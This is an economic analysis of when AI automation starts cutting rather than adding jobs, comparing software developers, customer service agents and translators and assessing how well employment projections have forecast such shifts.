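One benchmark is the number of jobs that would disappear if employers turned all the time that AI saves into job cuts. US workers spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. For the period of the Budget Lab comparison, workers' reports imply that each hour of use saved about 0.36 hours. Under this benchmark, if people in an occupation spend 10 percent of their time using AI, employment in it would fall by about 3.5 percent.

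The Budget Lab comparison rules out only falls larger than 0.39 for each unit of AI time, or about 3.8 percent in this occupation. For Chandar's comparison, the limit is 0.45 and the benchmark is 0.35. So neither comparison can rule out that employers turned every hour saved into job cuts.

The benchmark corresponds to a demand elasticity, ε, of zero, meaning customers buy no more when the price falls. The comparisons do not rule out that case, so they are not evidence that demand has grown enough to protect jobs.

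These studies also do not contradict the payroll results for young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a 19 percent fall in their number would reduce total employment by less than 2 percent, which is too little for most of the studies to detect.

Meng and Chen's calculation has its own weaknesses. It assumes that occupations respond the same way to each hour of AI use and that hours of use are proportional to exposure, which nobody has measured in enough detail. They also chose some of their methods after seeing the employment results. Using different data on 686 occupations, they estimate that a study with the same result could exclude the benchmark only if its statistical error were 51 to 64 percent smaller. Any effect will also become easier to detect as AI use grows, because the time saved and the job losses it could cause will be larger.

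### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest published estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. In November 2026 they reported that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

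The fall of 700,000 is a change in actual employment, but the gap of 1.5 million depends on how fast white-collar employment is assumed to grow without AI. If that growth after 2019 would have been 0.3 percentage points a year slower than assumed, the gap would be about 700,000 smaller. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

A gap for all white-collar work also cannot show which occupations have passed a crossover. Suppose AI eliminated 200,000 bookkeeping jobs and added 100,000 in financial analysis. The net loss of 100,000 would overstate the threat to analysts and understate it for bookkeepers.

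The report's figures on job postings are closer to the payroll evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. If entry-level jobs usually make up 20 percent of an industry's postings, that is a fall to between 18.4 and 19.4 percent. The average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when employers may have been unusually willing to take beginners.

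### Whether fewer junior jobs signal a crossover

A fall in junior hiring can start a long decline that takes years to show clearly in total employment. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, and 2,500 people join it each year at age 22 and stay for 40 years. If employers permanently cut hiring by a fifth, after four years there are 20 percent fewer workers aged 22 to 25, but the total has fallen by only 2 percent. The total is down 5 percent after ten years and 20 percent after forty.

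But the same fall in junior employment can occur in an occupation that is still growing. Junior work is often a small part of a service's cost, so automating it adds too few sales to offset the loss of junior jobs, but those sales still raise demand for senior workers.

Suppose junior staff make up a fifth of an accounting firm's employees and 15 percent of its costs, and senior staff make up the rest. AI takes over half of the junior work at a fifth of the cost, and the firm's prices fall by 6 percent. The table shows what happens to employment if wages stay the same and each unit of output needs as much senior work as before.

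| ε | Junior jobs | Senior jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −47% | +6% | −4% |
| 2 | −43% | +13% | +2% |

Junior jobs fall by almost the same amount in both cases, but automation reduces total employment in one and increases it in the other. So junior employment alone cannot show whether the occupation has passed its crossover. The 41-country results resemble the case with more elastic demand, and the results for small Danish firms resemble the case with less elastic demand, although firms can also grow or shrink for other reasons.

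Employers may also be filling some jobs with experienced workers instead of beginners, which would make the workforce older without changing the number of jobs. They might do this if, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books, while experienced workers rely more on what they have learned in practice.

This can last only as long as there are enough experienced people to hire. In the model in *Execution and Evaluation*, a drop in beginners does not affect the number of senior workers until the missing beginners would have become senior. Employers may then face a shortage of senior workers and have to pay them more. If so, employment in the occupation could fall because too few people had trained for it, even if demand for its work was still growing.

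Hiring records could help distinguish a shift towards experienced workers from a fall in demand for the whole occupation. If employers are only shifting towards experienced workers, they should hire more of them from outside the occupation as they hire fewer juniors. If they need fewer people overall, hiring should fall at every age, with beginners affected first because they depend most on new vacancies. In the ADP data, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent, which fits a shift towards experienced workers better. But that growth includes people already in these jobs who aged into the group, and it comes only from firms that survived.

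Even a confirmed fall in total hiring would not be enough to identify a crossover. A recession or a move of work abroad could also reduce hiring, and payroll records don't include output or prices.

Growth or decline in one group of firms doesn't show whether the whole occupation is growing or shrinking. Suppose firms that adopt AI employ a tenth of the people in an occupation, and their employment in it falls 25 percent below trend. Total employment in the occupation is then 2.5 percent below trend if other firms stay on trend, but it is unchanged if other firms take over the customers and hire the same number of people. An exposed occupation can also lose share within firms that are expanding, as Hampole and colleagues found for earlier kinds of AI.

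In Denmark, employment fell in AI-exposed industries, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the pattern to adopters shrinking more than their competitors. The rest arose because these industries contained more shrinking firms of every kind, including firms that reported no use of AI. Some of those firms may have lost business to competitors that used AI, or because customers used AI themselves. They may equally have faced weak demand unrelated to AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same industry cannot distinguish these causes.

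## Software developers, customer service agents and translators compared

Software developers, customer service agents and translators all count as highly exposed to AI because it can help with much of their work. They differ in the conditions that determine when automation stops adding jobs and starts cutting them: how much more customers buy when the price falls, how much of the work machines do and at what cost, how hard the job is to split, and whether customers can bypass it. AI may be adding jobs in one of these occupations while cutting them in the other two.

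### Software developers

The United States had 1,717,800 software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 1,693,800 for 2024, so the occupation grew by 1.4 percent in a year. Lemire found in *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026) that developers also made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average salaries were slightly higher.

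However, the Bureau now projects growth of 10 percent over ten years, down from the 16 percent it projected a year ago. It expects fewer developers in 2035 than it previously expected for 2034.

Vacancies suggest that employers increasingly want experienced people. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15 percent rise in US software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles, and a fall of about 20 percent in young developers' employment. That fall resembles the payroll results for young workers in other exposed occupations. Software postings peaked before ChatGPT existed, as Pallás points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* (2026), so AI chatbots cannot have started the slump in hiring.

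Technology companies may have stopped expanding their engineering teams. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) finds that demand for engineers has stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 of these companies. This may be consistent with the rise in listings, since many developers work in other industries. Finance and insurance employ 11 percent of US developers and manufacturing 8 percent, while software publishers employ only 10 percent.

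Demand for software is probably elastic. Richmond's rough estimates, which come from a language model, put the elasticity near the top of a range that ends at about 1.8.

### How much of a developer's work AI does

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing to sell shares to the public, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The filing also states that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

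These two figures show why the share of code written by Claude is a poor measure of the automated share, *a*. If engineers still wrote a tenth of the code at 45 times the old volume, each would write four and a half times as much by hand as in 2024. Claude would have to write about 98 percent of the code for engineers to write only as much by hand as they did then. Also, *a* covers only the work that a given product originally required, so code that nobody would have written without AI does not raise it. Much of the extra code may be tests, experiments and single-use tools.

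OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the share of whole tasks that agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) complete without help, which is closer to a measure of finished work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, which appear below with two figures from Anthropic.

| Measure | AI's share |
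|---|---|
| Code contributions at Anthropic, September 2026 | over 90% |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | 26% |
| OpenAI tasks of 2–4 hours completed unaided, October 2026 | 46% (23% in March) |
| OpenAI tasks of 4–8 hours completed unaided, October 2026 | 35% (13% in March) |
| Success at monitoring training runs at OpenAI | 79% |
| Success at writing the code that runs models for users at OpenAI | 25% |

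The second row comes from Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

OpenAI's percentages don't measure *a* either. They cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed between March and October. If people learned which tasks suit agents, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. A failed attempt can also create extra work for someone, while a task that needs one short intervention counts as a failure even though the agent did most of it.

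OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one such intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The agents did little high-level planning. In November OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development", Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

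AI can write a well-defined program very cheaply. Import AI (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing software. Models rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one run, and two models rebuilt one program, gotree, for $100 to $400, the cost of 1.5 to 6 hours of work at the median US developer's pay. If a developer would need a week, the machine costs 4 to 15 percent as much as the labour. But the models were copying finished programs, and for a new product someone must first decide what it has to do.

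Heavy everyday use costs much more. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000. The median US developer earns about $520 per working day. OpenAI doesn't have to pay list prices and may gain a great deal from faster research, but an insurance company could hardly justify such a bill for routine software maintenance.

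### Code review as a bottleneck

The best evidence from ordinary employers comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). It uses records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams, covering about 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It compares firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times with one another and with firms that had not adopted any.

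Coding assistants, which suggest code as a person types, had small effects, but agents had larger ones. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers added 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests, which are batches of code for colleagues to review.

Finished output grew much less. Chen and Stratton counted the issues firms resolved. An issue is a fix or feature, and it is complete only when the code is in use. They found no significant increase, and their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. They also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, in case firms were tackling bigger issues instead of more of them. The average predicted time did not change.

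Code review used up most of the missing gain. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers commented more and sent back a larger share of the code for revision. Suppose a feature takes 20 hours of developers' time, of which 8 go to writing code, 4 to reviewing it and 8 to everything else. An agent cuts the writing to 3 hours, but the review now takes 6. The feature still takes 17 hours, so *a* is only 0.15 even if the agent writes nearly all the code. If better software then halved the review time, *a* would double to 0.3.

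The study found no significant effect on employment. For agents, its estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total staff, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8 percent. Combined with the result for output, this gives a rough upper limit on *a*. If output grew by 12 percent and the number of engineers fell by 13.8 percent, both at the edge of what the estimates allow, labour per unit fell by 23 percent. If staff numbers did not change, the limit is 11 percent.

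The limit applies to the average adopting firm up to March 2026, including its engineers who hardly used the tools. Agents have improved since then. The count of resolved issues also ignores differences in code quality, and the comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. This is plausible, though a fast-growing firm might also get its approvals through faster.

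### Whether developers have passed the crossover

Coding is easier to separate from a software developer's job than the other tasks are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that coding "is not their primary responsibility" for developers, who also work out what users need, design the system and maintain it. The Bureau counts computer programmers, who mainly write and test code, separately. Vault's *Industry Outlook* cites an official projection that programmers' jobs will fall by 10 percent between 2023 and 2033, partly because companies are automating repetitive programming and partly because developers are taking over the harder programming. Some of the growth in developers' employment therefore comes from work that programmers used to do.

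Customers can get simple websites and small tools without hiring a developer, which may be why freelance web development posts have probably fallen. A hospital is unlikely to replace its records system this way, because an error could have serious consequences and the system has to work with many others. Rachitsky finds that product managers, who decide what a team should build, are doing better than engineers. That could mean deciding what to build has become the scarce part of the work, or that some managers now build things without an engineer. Data on openings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

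In the model with one occupation and a constant machine cost, the crossover depends heavily on the unknown elasticity, ε. If machines cost a fifth as much as labour and ε is 1.8, the crossover is at an *a* of about 0.69, far above the limit from the 718 firms. If ε is 1.3 at the same machine cost, the crossover is at 0.17, and some firms may have passed it. If machines cost half as much as labour, automation cuts jobs from the start at either value of ε.

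The odds are only somewhat better than even that developers have not yet reached their crossover, the point where further automation starts cutting jobs. Demand looks elastic, the effective automated share at ordinary firms was still low in early 2026, and employment has grown. The employment growth is the weakest of these reasons, because the boom in building AI products requires developers whether or not AI makes them more productive. That boom could delay the employment peak without moving the crossover.

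### Customer service agents

Demand for support depends mostly on how many customers have problems, so it is probably inelastic. Suppose support labour accounts for 4 percent of a broadband provider's costs, and AI that costs nothing to use halves the labour needed. If the provider passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 2 percent. Even with an ε of 1.5 for broadband, it gains only 3 percent more subscribers, and its support staff shrinks by 48 percent.

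Companies could instead use the saving to offer more support, for example at night or in more languages. They might also shorten the long waits that discourage customers from calling. This would protect jobs only if human agents handled many of the extra contacts, but questions about delivery dates and forgotten passwords are the easiest to automate.

Early AI tools helped customer service agents instead of replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 agents and found that those with an AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. If the number of problems had stayed the same, the company would have needed about 13 percent fewer hours of work.

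Newer systems answer customers themselves. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents.

The share of contacts that AI resolves usually overstates the labour it saves, because AI resolves the easy ones. Suppose a company gets 600 simple questions a day that take four minutes each and 400 difficult ones that take fifteen. If AI answers all the simple ones, it resolves 60 percent of contacts but saves only 29 percent of the agents' time. If a tenth of the customers it answered then call back and need ten minutes with a person, the saving drops to 21 percent. A company would miss this drop if it counted every chat that its software ended as a resolved one.

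Whether AI is cheaper than human agents depends on where the agents work. Intercom, a software company, has charged 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolves. If a contact takes ten minutes, a human agent paid $20 an hour costs $3.33 in wages, so the AI costs 30 percent as much. An agent abroad paid $4 an hour costs 67 cents, which is less than the AI. At a given price, AI should therefore replace agents in rich countries first, though employers also pay for offices, training and supervision, and AI prices are falling.

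A company can easily divide customer service contacts between AI and people, because one customer's question does not depend on the next customer's. Dividing a single contact is hard, because a simple question can turn into a complicated one. When that happened at the Hangzhou firm, switching between AI and human agents cost too much.

Some companies have given AI too much of the customer service work. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that its focus on cost had lowered the quality of support, and the company began recruiting people again. That August, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had made after introducing a voice bot, and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant. But in September 2025 the chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI agents for customer service, said that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. These are only a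 few publicised cases, and Salesforce has a product to promote, but they suggest that the early reversals made the cuts smaller without ending the use of AI.

Customers can also bypass agents when an app lets them track a parcel or change a booking, or when a company fixes the fault that caused the calls. Customers were doing this long before language models. US employment of customer service representatives fell from nearly 3 million in 2018 to about 2.8 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projected that it would fall another 5 percent by 2034.

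Moving work abroad could explain part of the American decline. The Philippine outsourcing association counted 1.57 million workers in 2022 and 1.82 million in 2024, although these totals include accounting, software and other services. India's outsourcing workforce had almost stopped growing. Reuters reported in October 2025, citing the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, that it had grown by fewer than 17,000 in each of the previous two years, compared with 130,000 in 2022–23. Neither set of figures separates out customer service agents or the effect of AI.

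Customer service has very likely passed its crossover. With an elasticity below 1, automation cuts jobs from the first step, so this conclusion does not depend on the precise value of *a*. Growth in the Philippines is consistent with this conclusion, because a country can gain jobs from abroad while AI reduces the number of agents needed worldwide. The conclusion would be wrong if better support attracted many more contacts that people still had to handle, and published totals of automated chats cannot rule that out.

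### Translators

Official US figures combine translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech and sign language. Slator, a language-industry publication, reports that there were 68,200 in 2016 and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 80,300 by 2026. The number reached 78,300 in 2023. It then fell to 75,300 in 2024, according to O\*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*, and to 73,900 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*.

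Nearly all of the fall since 2023 was among the self-employed. They held 32 percent of the jobs in 2023, according to Slator, and 28 percent in 2025, which implies that their number fell from about 25,000 to 21,000. The number of employees hardly changed. Freelance work is also where a fall in demand for translation should appear first.

The loss among translators may be larger than the combined count shows. If half of the 78,300 people were translators and the number of interpreters did not change, the loss of 4,400 jobs, which is 6 percent of the whole group, would be 11 percent of translators. The Bureau expects video relay services, which let deaf people make calls through an interpreter, to increase demand for sign language interpreters. If the number of interpreters grew as a result, the loss among translators would be larger still.

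Pay has also fallen relative to other work. The median employee in the combined occupation earned 25 percent more than the median US worker in 2016 and 18 percent more in 2025. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* finds that translators' share of US employment is almost 20 percent below its peak.

If machines had only made translation easier, so that more people could do it, pay would have fallen but employment should have grown, as it did for inventory clerks. A fall in both suggests weaker demand for translators' labour.

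*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) provides the best evidence that machine translation contributed to translator job losses. Translator employment declined in parts of the United States where more people adopted Google Translate. The full study, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, compared 695 local labour markets after the app's release in 2010. The result held when they used an instrumental variable, a method that relies on differences in adoption unrelated to other causes of job loss.

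A comparison of local markets can miss some lost work because translators often work online for clients elsewhere. For example, a translator in Ohio can lose work because a company in California has started using Google Translate. The comparison could also pick up other differences between areas if the instrument did not remove them all.

If the finding is right, machine translation was reducing employment while the total number of interpreters and translators was still growing. The occupation would then have passed its crossover well before its headcount began to fall. The finding comes from comparing areas with more and less adoption, so it also suggests that employment was already lower than it would have been with little machine translation. That would put translators past their break-even point too.

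Machine translation costs almost nothing per page, and many services are free. Most of the remaining expense is post-editing, in which a translator corrects the machine's text. With machines this cheap, automation should add jobs as long as ε is above 1, so falling employment suggests either that demand for edited translation is inelastic or that many clients skip the translator. Someone who wants to understand a foreign web page or email, for example, can get a translation in seconds without asking what a professional would charge.

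Text is also easy to separate from the rest of the job. A company can have a machine translate a manual and pay a person to check only the safety warnings. Interpreting in a hospital or courtroom is much harder to split, because the interpreter must respond to people as they speak, and most states require court interpreters to hold a certificate. The Bureau still considers human translation better than machine translation in most cases, but that protects translators only where clients will pay more for the better translation.

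### Whether more translated text meant more human work

The volume of translated text has grown enormously. Google said in 2016 that its service translated more than 100 billion words a day. Matching that would take 40 million human translators, each translating 2,500 words a day. Most of this text would never have become paid work, so its growth is little evidence of demand for translators.

The amount of work left for translators depends on how much text they edit and how fast they edit it. Suppose a company's translators used to translate a million words a year by hand, which took 400 working days. The company now translates 20 million words by machine and pays people to edit 5 percent of them, at twice the old speed. The human work has halved to 200 days, even though the volume of text has grown 20-fold. It would have stayed at 400 days only if people edited 10 percent of the text.

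Cheap translation has created some new work, such as editing product descriptions that a shop would once have left in English. It could also raise demand for language skills in other occupations, if the shop then needed staff to deal with its foreign customers. But Frey and Llanos-Paredes found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign language skills in general. This finding and the fall in employment since 2023 suggest that less work has been created than lost.

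Translators are therefore the clearest of the three cases, and have almost certainly passed the point where automation starts cutting jobs instead of adding them. The official data do not count interpreters separately, so they do not show whether interpreters have passed it too.

### The three occupations side by side

In the table, M marks an entry that someone has measured and I marks one inferred from other evidence.

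| | Software developers | Customer service agents | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment | 1.72 million in 2025, rising (M) | About 2.8 million in 2024, below 2018 (M) | 73,900 in 2025 including interpreters, down since 2023 (M) |
| Response of demand | Probably elastic (I) | Inelastic (I) | Inelastic for edited text (I) |
| Automated share | At most about 0.23 at the average adopter by March 2026 (I) | About 0.13 with an early assistant, more where AI answers customers (I) | High for routine text (I) |
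| Machine cost | $100–400 to rebuild one program (M) | 99 cents per resolved conversation at one supplier (M) | Almost nothing before editing (I) |
| Splitting the job | Coding separates easily (I), but review slows output (M) | Easy between contacts, hard within them (I) | Easy for text (I) |
| Bypass by customers | Simple websites and tools (I) | Apps and fewer faults (I) | Widespread (I) |
| Side of the crossover | Probably before it (I) | Very likely past it (I) | Almost certainly past it (I) |

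## Whether the crossover can be forecast

Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting which broad groups of occupations would grow, but much worse at predicting how far a particular occupation would shrink and when. A crossover is harder to forecast than a change in headcount, because the forecaster must also estimate what employment would have been with less automation.

### The record of official projections

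The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year projections for about 800 occupations. For 2014 to 2024, it correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86 percent of the time, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. An earlier evaluation reports 78 percent for occupations from 2006 to 2016.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because most occupations grow along with the population. Eighteen of the 22 major groups grew between 2014 and 2024, so predicting growth for all 22 would have been right 82 percent of the time. BLS expected two groups to shrink, and four did.

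BLS was less accurate about the size of employment changes. It projected average growth of 6.5 percent, but actual growth was 12.9 percent, largely because the economy recovered from one recession and then from the pandemic. A fairer test compares its projections of each occupation's share of employment with a naive forecast in which no share changes. BLS was more accurate for 475 detailed occupations and less accurate for 345. Its total error was 7 percent smaller than the naive forecast's, and its error for office and administrative support was 30 percent smaller.

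In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Michael Handel looked at occupations that writers on automation often cite as at risk. The table compares BLS projections for some of them with what happened.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisors | +30.1% | +30.4% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
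| Paralegals and legal assistants | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |

Of the 26 occupations in Handel's figures for that decade, twelve shrank, three of them by less than 1 percent. BLS had projected a decline for only four of the twelve. Its projection for all 26 together was still close, at 7.8 percent growth against an actual 7.5 percent, because even very large errors for single occupations can cancel out in a total.

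Timing is harder to score, because a ten-year projection gives only an end point. An occupation could grow for six years and shrink for four without contradicting it. In its projections for 2019 to 2029, BLS anticipated the turn in customer service, projecting a 2 percent fall after a decade of rapid growth. But it also projected that the number of interpreters and translators would grow from 77,400 to 92,900, and by 2025 there were only 73,900. BLS projected large losses for bank tellers only after years of decline.

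BLS sometimes adjusts a projection for a technology that has not yet affected the data. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes one case in which BLS made such an adjustment and one in which it decided not to. In 2004, digital cameras were about to replace film, so BLS projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 percent in ten years. It fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, BLS decided not to adjust for self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

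BLS was right about the direction both times, but its own economists chose these examples, which therefore do not show how often such judgements succeed. The photographic workers lost their jobs to an adjacent technology that removed the need to develop film, so their case provides little evidence about forecasting a crossover. BLS also underestimated their losses, which fits a wider pattern. Heppner (2025) finds in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* that the mix of jobs has historically changed two to three times as much as BLS projected.

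### How the official projections treat AI

The newest projections assume technology will advance at its historical pace. If it advances much faster, BLS methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results", according to the technical note to BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026). BLS has no data on how AI's effect on productivity will differ between industries, and regards guesses as too speculative to include. It also assumes full employment in 2035, so if productivity growth sped up equally in all industries, that would not change its job projections.

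BLS adjusts its projections for AI only where it finds convincing evidence. It projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4 percent, by 2035, and that computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7.3 percent. These figures are most useful as a rough baseline of employment under ordinary AI progress, against which to measure faster change.

Alongside its projections, BLS now sorts occupations into four levels of AI exposure. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that a category is not a forecast of growth or decline. Three of the five measures behind the categories are based on AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023, and none of the five accounts for bottlenecks between tasks.

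Eighteen occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI lost 0.2 percent of their jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). This early difference is in the expected direction, but one percentage point in one year is too small to show that AI caused it.

### Frey and Osborne's risk scores

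In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that computers could take over 47 percent of US jobs, perhaps within a decade or two. Their estimate became the best-known forecast in the field, and Fortune (2023) credits it with laying the foundation for current fears about AI and work. But it covered which jobs machines would be technically able to do, not how many people each occupation would employ, so only its ranking of occupations can be compared with later employment.

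The ranking had some predictive value. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank critical of such forecasts, found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses from 2013 to 2021, so the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in losses. Employment of insurance underwriters, rated among the occupations at highest risk, grew by 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, rated at lowest risk, fell by 8.9 percent.

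*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the scores with employment from 2019 to 2024 for 70 occupations. Average employment fell by 3 percent in the high-risk group and 6 percent in the moderate-risk group, and both did worse than the low-risk group. Results varied widely between occupations. In the high-risk group, employment fell by 51 percent for telemarketers but grew by 9 percent for technical writers and 131 percent for fashion models. Without fashion models, the high-risk group's average loss would double to about 6 percent.

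Broady and colleagues also used a newer score, based on what people do with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and it did worse over the same years. Employment grew 4 percent in the occupations where AI was most applicable and fell 1 percent in those where it was least applicable. Most of this period came before AI could do much of anyone's job, so the result mainly shows that other causes can easily outweigh exposure to AI.

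The relationship between technology and jobs can hold for decades and then reverse. Using patents and census data, Schmidt and colleagues found that occupations whose cognitive tasks were exposed to new technology tended to gain jobs before the computer era and to lose them after the 1960s. A forecaster in 1960 who relied on the previous fifty years would have wrongly expected new technology to add office jobs.

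### What economists expect from AI

Recent surveys show more agreement about clerical work than about software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and forecasters with a strong record about what they expected by 2030 and 2050. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists.

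The economists put clerical workers near the bottom of a ranking of occupations by expected job growth to 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. They expected losses in blue-collar occupations more often than in white-collar ones. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, by contrast, AI shifts demand towards lower-paid and more male-dominated work. Both can be right if other causes, such as factory automation, cut more blue-collar jobs than AI adds. The ranking gives no percentage for any occupation, so it can't be scored on the size of the changes.

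In a "rapid" scenario, where AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030 and outperforms all customer service agents and paralegals, the economists still expected 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050. That is down from 62 percent, and they attributed about half of the fall to AI. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI progress would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

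Economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower employment in software. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) surveyed about 120 economists and labour-market experts about the following year. Software development ranked near the top of both the occupations they expected to lose the most jobs because of AI and those they expected to gain the most. One would expect this disagreement if ε for software is uncertain and close to the threshold. For employment as a whole, 52 percent expected AI to be at least a mild drag and 35 percent expected a net gain.

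Executives' warnings sometimes give a size and a date but no probability. Dario Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. Because he said "could", five years without such losses would not strictly prove him wrong. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* argues that such forecasts often move too quickly from what AI can do to what will happen to jobs, as Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists did.

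### How errors in the inputs move the crossover

The formula for the crossover shows why experts can agree about AI's abilities and still disagree about jobs. With a constant ε and machines that cost *m* times the labour they replace, the formula can be rearranged as

*a*\* = 1 − *m* / [(1 − *m*)(ε − 1)], for ε above 1

The subtracted fraction is the share of the original work that people still do when automation starts cutting jobs. The table lists *a*\* for several values of ε and *m*.

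| ε | *m* = 0.3 | *m* = 0.2 | *m* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | cuts jobs from the start | 0% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 50% | 78% |
| 2 | 57% | 75% | 89% |
| 3 | 79% | 87.5% | 94% |

An error in ε shifts the forecast crossover most when ε is low. With *m* at 0.2, an error of 0.1 moves the crossover by about 10 percentage points if ε is near 1.5, but by only 2.5 points if it is near 2. Existing estimates have errors larger than 0.1, as Richmond's figures for teachers showed. If ε is estimated at 1.6 and could be off by 0.3 in either direction, the crossover could fall anywhere between 17 and 72 percent.

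The share of the saving that reaches customers can matter just as much. If ε is 1.5 and *m* is 0.2, the crossover is at 50 percent when firms pass on the whole saving. If they pass on only 80 percent, automation cuts jobs from the start.

Assuming a constant ε adds another error, which always makes the forecast crossover too late if demand becomes satiated. Suppose ε is 2 today and *m* is 0.1. A constant ε puts the crossover at 89 percent automation. In the lognormal market with a spread of 1, where ε falls as the price falls, the crossover comes at about 64 percent. Free machines would raise that only to 72 percent, so cheaper AI can postpone the crossover only to a limited extent.

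### Why cheaper AI has two effects on timing

The price of running an AI model is falling very quickly, but the machine cost in the formula, *m*, will fall more slowly because it also includes software, integration and insurance. Suppose *m* is 0.3, of which running the model accounts for 0.1. A tenfold fall in the price of the model lowers *m* to 0.21. With an ε of 1.5, this moves the crossover from 14 to 47 percent. Another tenfold fall moves it only to 50 percent, because almost all of the remaining cost is for other things. Firms may also spend the saving on newer, more expensive models that make fewer mistakes.

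A lower *m* moves the crossover to a higher automated share, but it also makes more tasks worth automating, so the occupation reaches any given share sooner. Suppose ε is 1.5. If *m* is 0.3 and *a* rises by 2 percentage points a year, the crossover comes after about seven years. If AI becomes cheap enough to lower *m* to 0.1 and *a* rises by 10 points a year, the crossover comes after about eight years. With *m* still at 0.1 and *a* rising by 20 points a year, it comes in less than four.

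Cheaper AI makes a much bigger difference to how much employment grows before the turn. In the first case, employment at the crossover is only 0.4 percent above its starting level, too little for anyone to notice. In the other two, it is 35 percent above. A fast, cheap technology could therefore produce a hiring boom followed closely by a decline.

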